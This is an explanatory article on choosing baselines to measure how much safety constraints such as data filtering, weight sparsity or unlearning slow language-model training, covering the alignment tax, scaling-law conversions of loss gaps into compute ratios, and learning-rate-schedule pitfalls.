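# Choosing the baseline when a safety constraint slows training

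## What a safety constraint costs, and compared with what

A safety constraint is a change that a developer makes to a model's training data, architecture, objective or supervision to make the model safer or easier to inspect. Many of these constraints also slow learning. To measure the slowdown, researchers need a baseline, a model trained without the constraint. There is more than one sensible way to match the two models for comparison, and the choice affects both the measured slowdown and the measured safety benefit.

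Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a language model with 254 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) on about 3.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English Wikipedia. In ordinary training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Each update is computed over a batch of text and is called a training step. The model's loss is its average prediction error, in nats per token, on text it never trained on. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%. Loss falls steeply early in training and then more and more slowly.

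Researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so they can later test the model as it was at, say, 80% of training. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in FLOPs. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying parameters by tokens by six, which gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for a model of this size and one pass through 3.7 billion tokens.

The constrained run also used Wikipedia. On articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labelled as biology, training updated only a small reserved set of weights. After training, the researchers set those weights to zero to remove the biology knowledge. The finished model predicted biology text much worse than the ordinary model, as intended, and articles on culture, geography and history slightly worse.

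How much a safety constraint slows training depends on the point of comparison. After full training runs, the constrained model had slightly higher loss on general subjects than the ordinary model, which could have reached that loss with about 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which share material with biology, the figure is 38%. Test questions might give a different figure, but Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, and they warn that it may not reflect performance on actual tasks.

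### Four comparisons

To compare the options, suppose a constrained run lasts 10,000 steps and ends at a loss of 2.90, and the constraint adds 10% to the compute of every step. The ordinary run reaches a loss of 2.90 at step 8,000, 2.80 at step 10,000 and, if it continues, 2.76 at step 11,000. Suppose also that the ordinary run matches the constrained run's final score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, at step 9,000.

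| Comparison | What it holds equal | Cost of the constraint in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched steps | The number of updates, or of tokens seen | 0.10 nats (2.90 against 2.80) |
| Matched compute | Total compute, including whatever the constraint adds | 0.14 nats (2.90 against 2.76) |
| Matched loss | Loss on a chosen set of texts | 27% of the compute |
| Matched capability | Scores on chosen tasks | 18% of the compute |

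The runs are the same in every row. The 27% is one minus the compute ratio, which is the 8,000 ordinary steps divided by the 11,000 steps' worth of compute that the constrained run used. The 18% comes from the same calculation with 9,000 ordinary steps. The two percentages differ because loss averages over every token in the test text, while a benchmark samples a few skills, and a constraint may slow some skills more than others.

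Safety constraints can apply to a model's knowledge, architecture or objective, or come from oversight. Shilov and colleagues constrained knowledge. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained architecture in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a model's weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that people could trace the few connections behind a given behaviour. For InstructGPT, OpenAI constrained the objective by training GPT-3 further to produce answers that human raters preferred. Constraints from oversight keep a model's behaviour open to checking. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) does this for the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It trains for monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from what it is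 shown. That training also changes the objective, so the kinds of constraint overlap.

### The alignment tax

The extra cost of building an aligned system (roughly, one that does what people intend) instead of an unaligned one is called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance in the tax, and describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so developers must deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI.

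Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an advanced aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing and cannot take the fastest route everywhere. His baseline was a rival project that has the same ideas and similar computing resources but cuts every possible corner. He proposed that a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, would normally need at least 50% or two years more calendar time than the baseline, whichever is less.

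The earliest use of "alignment tax" listed in Wiktionary is from a 2019 conference talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He shared the talk and its slides in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), where the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the overview slide applied the tax to alignment and not to making the system competent. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* describes the two ways Christiano saw of dealing with it. People can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or helping them to coordinate, or reduce it by favouring algorithms that are already alignable or making existing ones more so.

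Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the winter of 2022–23. A performance tax is a drop in what the aligned model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Leike guessed that InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He wrote that alignment took about nine months for GPT-3, and that by the time of the post OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three because it could reuse code and data. A constraint that slows learning can impose any of these taxes, depending on whether the developer accepts a weaker model, buys more compute or waits.

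Researchers have usually measured the performance tax in benchmark points, as OpenAI did when InstructGPT's scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests. Point losses are hard to compare when the starting scores differ. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose between their base and post-trained versions in 101 languages, on tests where guessing scores 50%. The largest Gemma 4 model, from Google, lost 11.3 points in the middle tier of languages by available resources and only 7.5 in the lowest tier. But the base model already scored close to chance in the lowest tier, so it had few points left to lose. The study's main measure therefore divides the drop by the base model's margin above chance, and this changes which languages appear to lose the most.

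Leike proposed measuring lost performance differently, by the extra inference compute (the compute a finished model uses to produce answers) needed to restore it. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance on some capability, the tax is T%. For example, if the aligned model has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one (best-of-2), it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

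Leike's other example should give a tax of 30% by his own definition, not 40%. He supposes that the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks and calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but the unaligned model would have drawn one answer on those tasks anyway. The average task now takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers, which is 30% more. Elsewhere in the post he counts only the extra, as when a 1,000% tax raises an alignment effort from 1% of a system's development cost to 11%.

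This comparison holds capability fixed and measures how much extra inference compute, instead of training compute, the constrained model needs. It suits a company that sells answers, since inference compute converts easily into money. It assumes that someone can tell which of several answers is best, and that more attempts will recover what the model lost. That may hold for a model that has become a little less reliable. It is much less likely to hold for a model that never learned the material, so inference compute is a poor measure for many constraints on knowledge.

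How large a tax is tolerable depends on what the system is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, while a tenfold or hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a system can keep up with its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks at least about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can create it sooner or not much later. In one of the paper's scenarios, the first system past some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive lead. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. In another scenario, AI agents take over the economy over several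 decades, and the date is mostly irrelevant.

These categories resemble Leike's taxes but use a different baseline. Leike's performance tax compares an aligned model with an unaligned version of itself, while Kokotajlo compares a system with whatever its competitors have. A model that performs 5% worse than its unconstrained version could still be well ahead of every competitor, or well behind them.

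The alignment tax can also be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted on LessWrong in September 2024, uses training on human feedback as its main example. It argues that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its base version, and that the leading laboratories all adopted the method because it made their models better. One commenter replied that raters probably reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. He argued that rewarding helpfulness alone would, if anything, increase capability, so training for harmlessness still carries a tax. Another commenter wanted to compare alignment spending with the best alternative use of the money. By that comparison, if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, the tax is positive even when alignment spending improves the model.

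Much of this dispute is about which baseline to use. Human-feedback training improves on the base model, but its safety component may well be a disadvantage compared with training for helpfulness only. The second comparison is the better way to measure a safety constraint's drawbacks, because a commercial rival with no interest in safety would still train its model to be helpful.

### Measuring the benefit

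A baseline also shows how much safer or more inspectable the constraint made the model. Gao and colleagues found that circuits, the smallest sets of connections that can perform a given task, were roughly 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) of comparable loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more training and inference compute than dense models of comparable capability (again defined by loss). If they had compared circuits at matched compute, the dense model would have been far more capable, and they could not have told how much of the difference in circuit size came from sparsity and how much from the capability gap.

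A similar problem arises with dangerous knowledge. Suppose that in the invented runs, the finished ordinary model gets 50 of 100 questions on hazardous chemistry right and the finished constrained model gets 40. The constrained model has learned less about everything, so the gap alone doesn't show that the constraint targeted dangerous knowledge. The constrained model's general loss equals that of the ordinary run at step 8,000, so a fairer comparison is with that checkpoint. If the checkpoint also gets 40 right, the constraint had no specific effect on dangerous knowledge, and the developer could have had the same safety with less training by stopping the ordinary run early. If the checkpoint gets 49, the constraint accounts for 9 points of the 10-point gap.

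The learned-less confound is the error of crediting a constraint with a safety gain that comes only from the model having learned less. Shilov and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. In a smaller experiment, they removed Spanish from a bilingual model and compared it with a model trained on data with 99% of the Spanish filtered out. Their finished model predicted English only about as well as the filtered-data model did 80% of the way through training. They therefore compared the two models' Spanish at equal English loss, and theirs was still worse at Spanish.

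A model that learns less can look less safe. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis covering dozens of models, found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with training compute. It warns that developers can pass off capability gains as safety progress. A model trained under a constraint that slows training will tend to score worse on such a benchmark because it is less capable, and at matched steps that drop can hide a real improvement in safety.

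## Turning a gap in loss into a multiple of compute

When researchers plot loss against compute for two training runs, the vertical gap between the curves is the difference in loss at equal compute, and the horizontal gap is the difference in compute at equal loss. Lowering loss by a tenth of a nat takes little compute early in training and much more later, so a gap in nats is on its own a poor measure of the extra compute needed. The horizontal gap is measured in compute, which developers pay for, and researchers usually express it as a ratio. To convert one gap into the other, they need to know how steeply the baseline's loss is falling.

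A scaling law is a formula for that fall. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

where C is compute and L is loss. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the excess above the floor, and the exponent b sets how fast the excess shrinks. With b = 0.15, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of it.

Suppose a constrained run uses compute C₁ and ends at loss L₁. Setting the baseline's loss equal to L₁ and solving for compute gives C₀ = (A / (L₁ − E))^(1/b), and the compute ratio is C₀/C₁. If L₀ is the loss the baseline would reach with the same compute C₁, then A = (L₀ − E)·C₁^b, and the ratio simplifies to

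compute ratio = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/b)

The power 1/b is large (6.7 when b = 0.15), so a small difference in loss becomes a much larger difference in compute.

In an invented example, the baseline's loss follows L = 1.8 + 1.2·x^(−0.15), where x is training compute as a multiple of a standard run's. At x = 1, the loss is 3.00. A constrained run with the same number of steps as the standard run ends at a loss of 3.03, and each step uses 20% more compute, so its x is 1.2.

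- At matched steps, the gap is 0.03.
- At matched compute, the gap is 0.062, because the baseline reaches 2.968 with x = 1.2.
- At matched loss, the baseline needs x = (1.2/1.23)^(1/0.15) = 0.848 to reach 3.03. Dividing by 1.2 gives a compute ratio of 0.71, or a compute penalty of 29%.

The ratio of 0.71 is the product of two factors. The constrained model learns less per step (0.848), and each step uses more compute (1/1.2, or 0.833). Better engineering might remove the extra compute per step without changing how much the model learns from each one.

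A ratio calculated with an exponent borrowed from someone else's models can be badly off. The constants that DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla models in 2022 imply an exponent of about 0.154. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers, the design behind most current language models, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. If the invented baseline had an exponent of 0.093, the gap of 0.03 at x = 1 would be a 23% penalty instead of 15%, even with equal compute per step.

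The same gap in loss also means a larger compute penalty as training budgets grow. If both models use the same compute per step and the constrained model is always 0.03 nats behind, the penalty is 15% at x = 1, where the baseline's excess over the floor is 1.2. At x = 1,000 the excess has shrunk to 0.426, so 0.03 nats is a larger share of it, and the penalty is about 36%. The loss gap alone doesn't show this increase.

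### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Whether the penalty grows with scale depends on how the constraint changes the loss curve. It might multiply the compute needed to reach any given loss by a constant. It might lower the exponent, so that the model gains less from each doubling of compute. Or it might raise the floor E, adding loss that no amount of training removes, which corresponds to a lower maximum test score.

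Each of these could produce the loss of 3.03 at x = 1 in the invented example, again with equal cost per step:

| What the constraint changes | Constrained curve | Penalty at x = 1 | At x = 1,000 | At x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed, by a constant factor | 1.8 + 1.23·x^(−0.15) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Exponent | 1.8 + 1.23·x^(−0.14) | 15% | 46% | 66% |
| Floor | 1.83 + 1.2·x^(−0.15) | 15% | 36% | 70% |

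All three curves pass through the same point, so a single measurement at x = 1 can't distinguish them. A second measurement nearby may not help much, because at x = 10 the loss gaps would be 0.021 for the constant factor, 0.042 for the exponent and 0.030 for the floor, and ordinary variation between training runs could obscure differences of that size. The researcher needs several widely spread budgets, with both models trained well at each. Even then, the researcher must extrapolate a long way from an affordable experiment to a commercial model. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which developed its own scaling law from about 1,000 trained models, warns that findings from small experiments frequently fail to transfer to production, where training often takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs.

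The compute ratio uses the amount of compute the baseline needs to match the constrained model, and here that amount always exists. But a developer who plans to make up for a constraint by buying more compute needs to know how much the constrained model needs to match the baseline, and when the constraint raises the loss floor, no amount may be enough. With a floor of 1.83, the constrained model can never match a baseline whose loss has fallen below 1.83, which happens at about x = 5 × 10¹⁰.

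### When the multiple depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues faced the same measurement problem when studying progress in AI algorithms. They define compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), where a better algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match what a worse one achieves with C. If the worse algorithm is the constrained one, f(C) is one divided by the compute ratio. They note that the function may be undefined at some levels of performance if one algorithm plateaus.

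Their main experiment compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token after another. They trained models of roughly 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight update) for both types. For each type, they then fitted a curve with a floor of 1.9 nats to the best loss at each compute budget. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the multiple nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

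By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues undid four later improvements to the Transformer together, the exponent barely changed (0.089 against 0.093). So both patterns occur, and you can't tell which one is present from the size of the effect in a small model. Extrapolation is also fragile when the exponents differ, as they did with the LSTM. The researchers estimated that all the innovations they considered had made training 3,360 times more efficient at the compute levels of 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, shifted that estimate to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

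The choice of reference model matters as much as scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token, trained with more compute every year. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers. With an outdated baseline, a safety constraint could therefore seem not to slow training, or even to speed it up, because the constrained Transformer is being compared with a design that nobody would now choose.

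Compute ratios measured one at a time don't reliably multiply, either. Gundlach and colleagues expected from the separate effects of the four improvements that undoing them all would multiply the compute needed by 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. They suggest that replacing one part of a modern design leaves the replacement mismatched with the rest. Two safety constraints, each tested alone against an ordinary model, might likewise require less extra compute together than their separate ratios imply, or they might require more. The only way to find out is to train a model with both.

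Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, propose a way to track gaps directly. They divide the error in one condition by the error in a reference condition and fit the result as a power of compute:

relative error = γ·C^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial disparity, and Δβ is the reference's exponent minus the other condition's. The gap narrows with scale if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive. The researchers trained 255 models on three datasets, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and mostly compared kinds of test text. When they trained on the openly licensed Common Pile, loss on humanities questions started 29% worse than on science and technology questions and ended within 5%. Some orderings reversed; for example, Singaporean English was harder for the models than Nigerian English at first but became easier at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

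The same method works for comparing ways of training. Held and colleagues applied it to optimizers, the rules that turn prediction errors into weight updates. An optimizer called Muon clearly beat the standard AdamW in small models, but its advantage flattened with scale, while two modifications intended to keep training stable became more useful. Ranking these options only at the smallest size would have undervalued the two modifications. Testing a safety constraint only on small models could likewise overstate or understate how much it slows training at larger scales.

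The relative law has no floor term, so it can mislead when the true curves have one. In the invented example, a constraint that only multiplies the compute needed gives a loss 1.0% above the baseline's at x = 1 and 0.5% above it at x = 1,000. The fitted Δβ would be negative, as if the constrained model were catching up, although its compute penalty stays at exactly 15%. A constraint that raises the floor gives gaps of 1.0% and 1.3% at the same two points, which would look like a difference in exponents. The relative law is good for detecting that a gap is changing, but explaining the change requires an estimate of the floor. The published estimates that Gundlach and colleagues collect for similar kinds of web text range from 1.68 to 2.01 nats.

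### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual measure is a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100% and often levels off well below that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

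R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The fit separates how good the method can get from how fast it gets there, while a single score combines the two.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and test it on 1,000 held-out problems. One experiment varied how much the model could write per problem. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the model made half of its gain by about 2,500 GPU-hours, and its fitted ceiling was 61%. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it took about 11,300 GPU-hours to make half of its gain, but its ceiling was 64.5%. Three repeated runs of the standard recipe suggested an error margin of about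 2 points on the ceiling, so the difference is probably real. The longer limit therefore looks worse at a small compute budget, although it is the better choice at a large one. Larger batches showed the same pattern.

The opposite case is the worrying one for a safety constraint, because a constraint that speeds up early progress but lowers the ceiling would pass a short test and fail a long one. Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing methods with a high ceiling first and improving efficiency afterwards. That suits a developer with a very large compute budget, but one who will stop at 3,000 GPU-hours may reasonably prefer the faster method.

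The ceiling also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in the basic setup. In the improved recipe, which included other fixes, removing that extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A constraint could similarly appear to lower the ceiling when it is actually worsening an instability in the baseline recipe.

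Khatri and colleagues' longest run of the 8-billion-parameter model levelled off near 65%. The S-shaped curve, fitted to the first half of that run, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted 100%, or 74% when some of the early points were left out. This favours the S-shaped curve, but only for runs long enough to show the bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only in a late stage that most reinforcement learning budgets never reach. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, fits about as well. The study found extrapolation highly reliable up to twice the compute in maths, with more variation in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also tested most of their predictions by doubling the compute. A short run can therefore support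 a forecast for one about twice as long, but a claim that a constraint leaves the ceiling unchanged needs runs that get near it.

### Two ways to build the ruler

To convert a gap in loss into a compute ratio, a researcher needs a curve showing the baseline's loss at each level of compute. One way to make the curve is to save checkpoints during a single baseline run and record the loss at each. Another, which takes more compute, is to train several baselines of different sizes to completion and draw a line through their final losses. Shilov and colleagues used both methods. The 80% figure for their bilingual model came from checkpoints, while the 5% and 38% penalties for the Wikipedia model came from four fully trained baselines with 34 million to 254 million parameters.

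Using checkpoints from the baseline run tends to make the slowdown from a constraint look smaller than it is. Most runs reduce the learning rate towards the end, which lowers the loss. The constrained model has gone through this stage but an earlier baseline checkpoint has not, so the checkpoint's loss is higher than that of a model whose training was planned to stop there. In the invented example, the baseline's checkpoint at x = 0.848 might have a loss of 3.05 instead of 3.03. The baseline run would then reach 3.03 somewhat later, and the penalty would come out below 15%.

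Model size has an effect in the same direction. Every checkpoint in a run has the size of the final model, but a smaller model is usually better for a smaller budget. DeepMind's Chinchilla constants give a rough idea of the effect for a compute-optimal run, meaning one that balances model size and data to get the lowest loss for its budget. Leaving the learning rate aside, a checkpoint halfway through has the loss that a separate compute-optimal run would reach with 49% of the full compute, a negligible difference. But a checkpoint at 1% of the run corresponds to a separate run with only 0.3% of the compute, so a slowdown of 100 times measured against checkpoints is about 340 times measured against separate runs. As far as size is concerned, either baseline works when a constraint mildly reduces general ability, but they give very different numbers for knowledge that a constraint has almost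 entirely removed.

A researcher also cannot fit a formula to the final losses of separate runs and use it on checkpoints from a single run, or the reverse. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the power law for final losses is too coarse to describe how loss changes within a run. Checkpoints may also hide the effect of model size. Held and colleagues found that making models larger shifted the gaps between varieties of English, whereas training a model of fixed size on more data left them almost unchanged. If the gap between a constrained model and its baseline behaves similarly, it could stay constant across checkpoints but change in a larger model.

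Completed runs avoid these problems but depend on good tuning at every size. If a baseline run is poorly tuned, its loss is too high. Ordinary training then seems to need more compute than it does to reach losses near that point, and the penalty looks too small. There are also usually few points, so the shape of the fitted curve matters. Shilov and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor. That is fairly harmless for small penalties, which depend only on the slope near the constrained model's loss. In the invented example, the floorless curve 3·x^(−0.06) has the right slope at x = 1 and gives the same 15% penalty, but at x = 1,000 it predicts a loss of 1.98 when the true figure is 2.23.

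Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, drew straight lines between completed baselines on logarithmic axes instead of choosing a formula. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They found that the slowdown on the material they removed grew with scale, which they interpret as a smaller exponent. The largest slowdown they report is more than 7,000-fold. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does in compute-optimal training, their baselines span only about an 870-fold range of compute, so the 7,000-fold figure would depend on extending the line below the smallest model.

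Either method, fitting curves across model sizes or comparing individual training runs, can give the larger multiple. Gundlach and colleagues report both for the same designs. Their modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM by the fitted curves and 5.9 times by individual runs. It was 1.33 times as efficient as a Transformer without its four later improvements by the fitted curves, and 2.7 times by individual runs. Expressed as a compute penalty, the older Transformer's disadvantage is 25% by the fitted curves and 63% by individual runs.

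## Comparing at matched steps or matched compute

In a comparison at matched steps, both models train on the same batches of text in the same order, and the result is the difference between their final losses, which requires no fitted curve. Most experiments start this way because researchers only have to copy the baseline's settings, switch the constraint on and train again. Since nothing else has changed, any gap larger than the ordinary variation between runs comes from the constraint.

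### When data is scarce

Comparing at matched steps works best when the developer will run out of data before compute. A hospital might have 50,000 clinical notes, or a company might have paid people for 20,000 judgements about which of two answers is better. The developer needs to know how much the model learns from each note or judgement, with and without the constraint, and two runs on the same batches measure that. If the constraint itself uses human judgements, for example to train a classifier that flags unsafe answers, those judgements should count toward the constrained model's total.

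A gap at equal data converts into an amount of data much as a gap at equal compute converts into compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a formula for large models trained on a limited dataset and stopped before they overfit:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

D is the number of tokens in the dataset and D_c is a constant. By this formula, if the constrained model's loss is 1% above the baseline's, the baseline could have reached the same loss with about 10% less data. If the gap is 3%, it could have done so with 27% less. The exponent comes from web text and the formula sets no minimum loss, so these figures are only a rough guide for clinical notes or human judgements.

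### When steps are not equal

A step count doesn't show how much compute each step uses. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested selective backprop, which computes the loss on a large pool of examples and updates the model mainly on the hardest ones. A comparison at matched steps ignores the compute used to score the rejected examples. Some safety constraints also add compute that a step count misses. In ordinary training, about a third of the compute is used for the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, and the rest for the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. A constraint that also runs a frozen copy of the model on every batch therefore adds about a third to the compute of each step.

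When a constraint drops or replaces text, "the same number of tokens" can describe several different experiments. Suppose a filter removes 1 billion tokens from a corpus of 10 billion. To keep the number of steps equal, the researcher has to fill the gap with new text the baseline never saw or repeat some of the remaining text. If the new text is better than what it replaced, the constrained model may even reach a lower general loss than the baseline. Stopping after 9 billion tokens avoids this but gives the constrained model fewer steps. A constraint may instead leave the flagged text in place but exclude it from the loss. Both models then read 10 billion tokens, but the constrained model learns to predict only 9 billion of them. A paper should therefore report both the number of tokens read and the number that contributed to the loss.

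Comparing at matched steps also doesn't rule out the possibility that the constrained model differs from the baseline only because it has learned less. The researcher still needs a control that was trained without the constraint and has learned equally little. This can be a checkpoint from partway through the baseline run or a shorter baseline trained from scratch, and the two give different answers.

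### Why a mid-run checkpoint looks worse

The difference comes from the learning rate. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate climbs quickly to a peak during a short warm-up and then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to 10% of the peak. Large updates make fast progress but overshoot, and much of the final improvement in loss comes as the updates shrink. Halfway through the run the rate is still about 55% of its peak, so a checkpoint from that point lacks much of that improvement.

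The learning-rate schedule therefore has to fit the length of the run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the final loss was lowest when the schedule ended at about the same point as training, regardless of model size. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) attributes the higher loss from an overlong schedule to incomplete annealing, meaning the learning rate never gets low enough. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) derives the same optimum from an error bound for convex problems, which are much simpler than training a language model.

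Kaddour and colleagues describe how checking a baseline before its schedule ends produces false speed-ups. Suppose two methods each run for 100,000 steps and end at the same loss, but the new method's steps are quicker, so it finishes in 20 hours instead of 24. The researcher checks the baseline at 20 hours, sees a higher loss and reports a speed-up. But the baseline's schedule was set to end at 24 hours, and a baseline planned for 20 hours might have done just as well.

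Comparing a finished model with a checkpoint from partway through another run is biased against the checkpoint. If a safety constraint adds 10% to the compute of each step, a researcher might match compute by comparing a finished 10,000-step baseline with the constrained run's checkpoint at step 9,091. This makes the constraint look worse than it is. Comparing a finished constrained model with an early baseline checkpoint makes the constraint look better than it is.

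Training a separate baseline for every comparison point solves the problem but takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) proposes holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only in a short final cooldown. The researcher can then start a cooldown from any saved checkpoint to get a finished model for that point. In a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a cooldown over the last 20% of training gave an average benchmark score of 46.2, against 46.3 for the cosine schedule. To get finished baselines at 50%, 80% and 100% of a run, separate cosine runs would take 2.3 times the compute of the full run. One constant-rate run with three cooldowns, each covering the last 20% of its baseline's training, would take about 1.26 times. Averaging the weights of neighbouring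 checkpoints also improves a mid-run model without extra training, though not as much as a cooldown.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the wrong explanation

The best-known argument about schedules is over how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of the budget should go to model size. By their estimate, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent close to 0.5, so model size and token count should each grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across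 a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning-rate schedule partly explains why Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan and colleagues had generally used one schedule for every model, lasting 250,000 steps or about 131 billion tokens, and estimated the loss of shorter runs from losses recorded along the way. Those estimates were too high, which made training on less data look less effective than it is.

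Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation. They reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.835 |
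| Counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant rate | 0.497 |

Matching the schedule accounts for about 0.03 of a total change of 0.34. The last row has no learning-rate decay and still agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues. Leaving the last layer out of the compute count mattered more, because that layer accounts for a small part of a large model's compute but most of a very small model's. The fixed warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, so the smallest models passed their best stopping point before it ended.

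*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It generated artificial losses from the Chinchilla formula, then excluded the parameters that encode the vocabulary from the model size and used only small models, as Kaplan and colleagues had. Those two changes alone produced an exponent near 0.73. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, which attributes the result to early, unconverged training curves. That explanation accounts for the warm-up problem, which occurs early in training, but not for the accounting error.

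Mid-run checkpoints are still unsafe to use as baselines. Porian and colleagues also found that learning rate decay lowered the loss substantially, including in their larger runs. Decay hardly changed the exponent because it improved models of every size, so the best size for each budget stayed about the same. But when a researcher compares a finished constrained model with an unfinished baseline, only the constrained model has gone through the full decay, so the effect doesn't cancel.

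### What matched compute has to include

Comparing at matched compute is usually closer to the choice a developer actually faces. But the comparison is only as accurate as the count of compute used, and a safety constraint can add compute in several places.

- **Extra passes.** Any scoring of examples, second model or repeated computation counts, even if it changes no weights.
- **Classifiers and labels.** Running a classifier over the training text costs about n/(3N) of the main run, where n is the classifier's size and N the model's. A classifier with 100 million parameters adds 3% to the training of a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.03% to that of a 100-billion-parameter model. Small experiments therefore exaggerate this cost. Human labels cost money instead of compute, and a developer can reuse them for later models.
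- **Tuning runs.** A new method needs new settings, and finding them takes training runs. Porian and colleagues found that their search for good settings cost about as much as one of their full scaling experiments.
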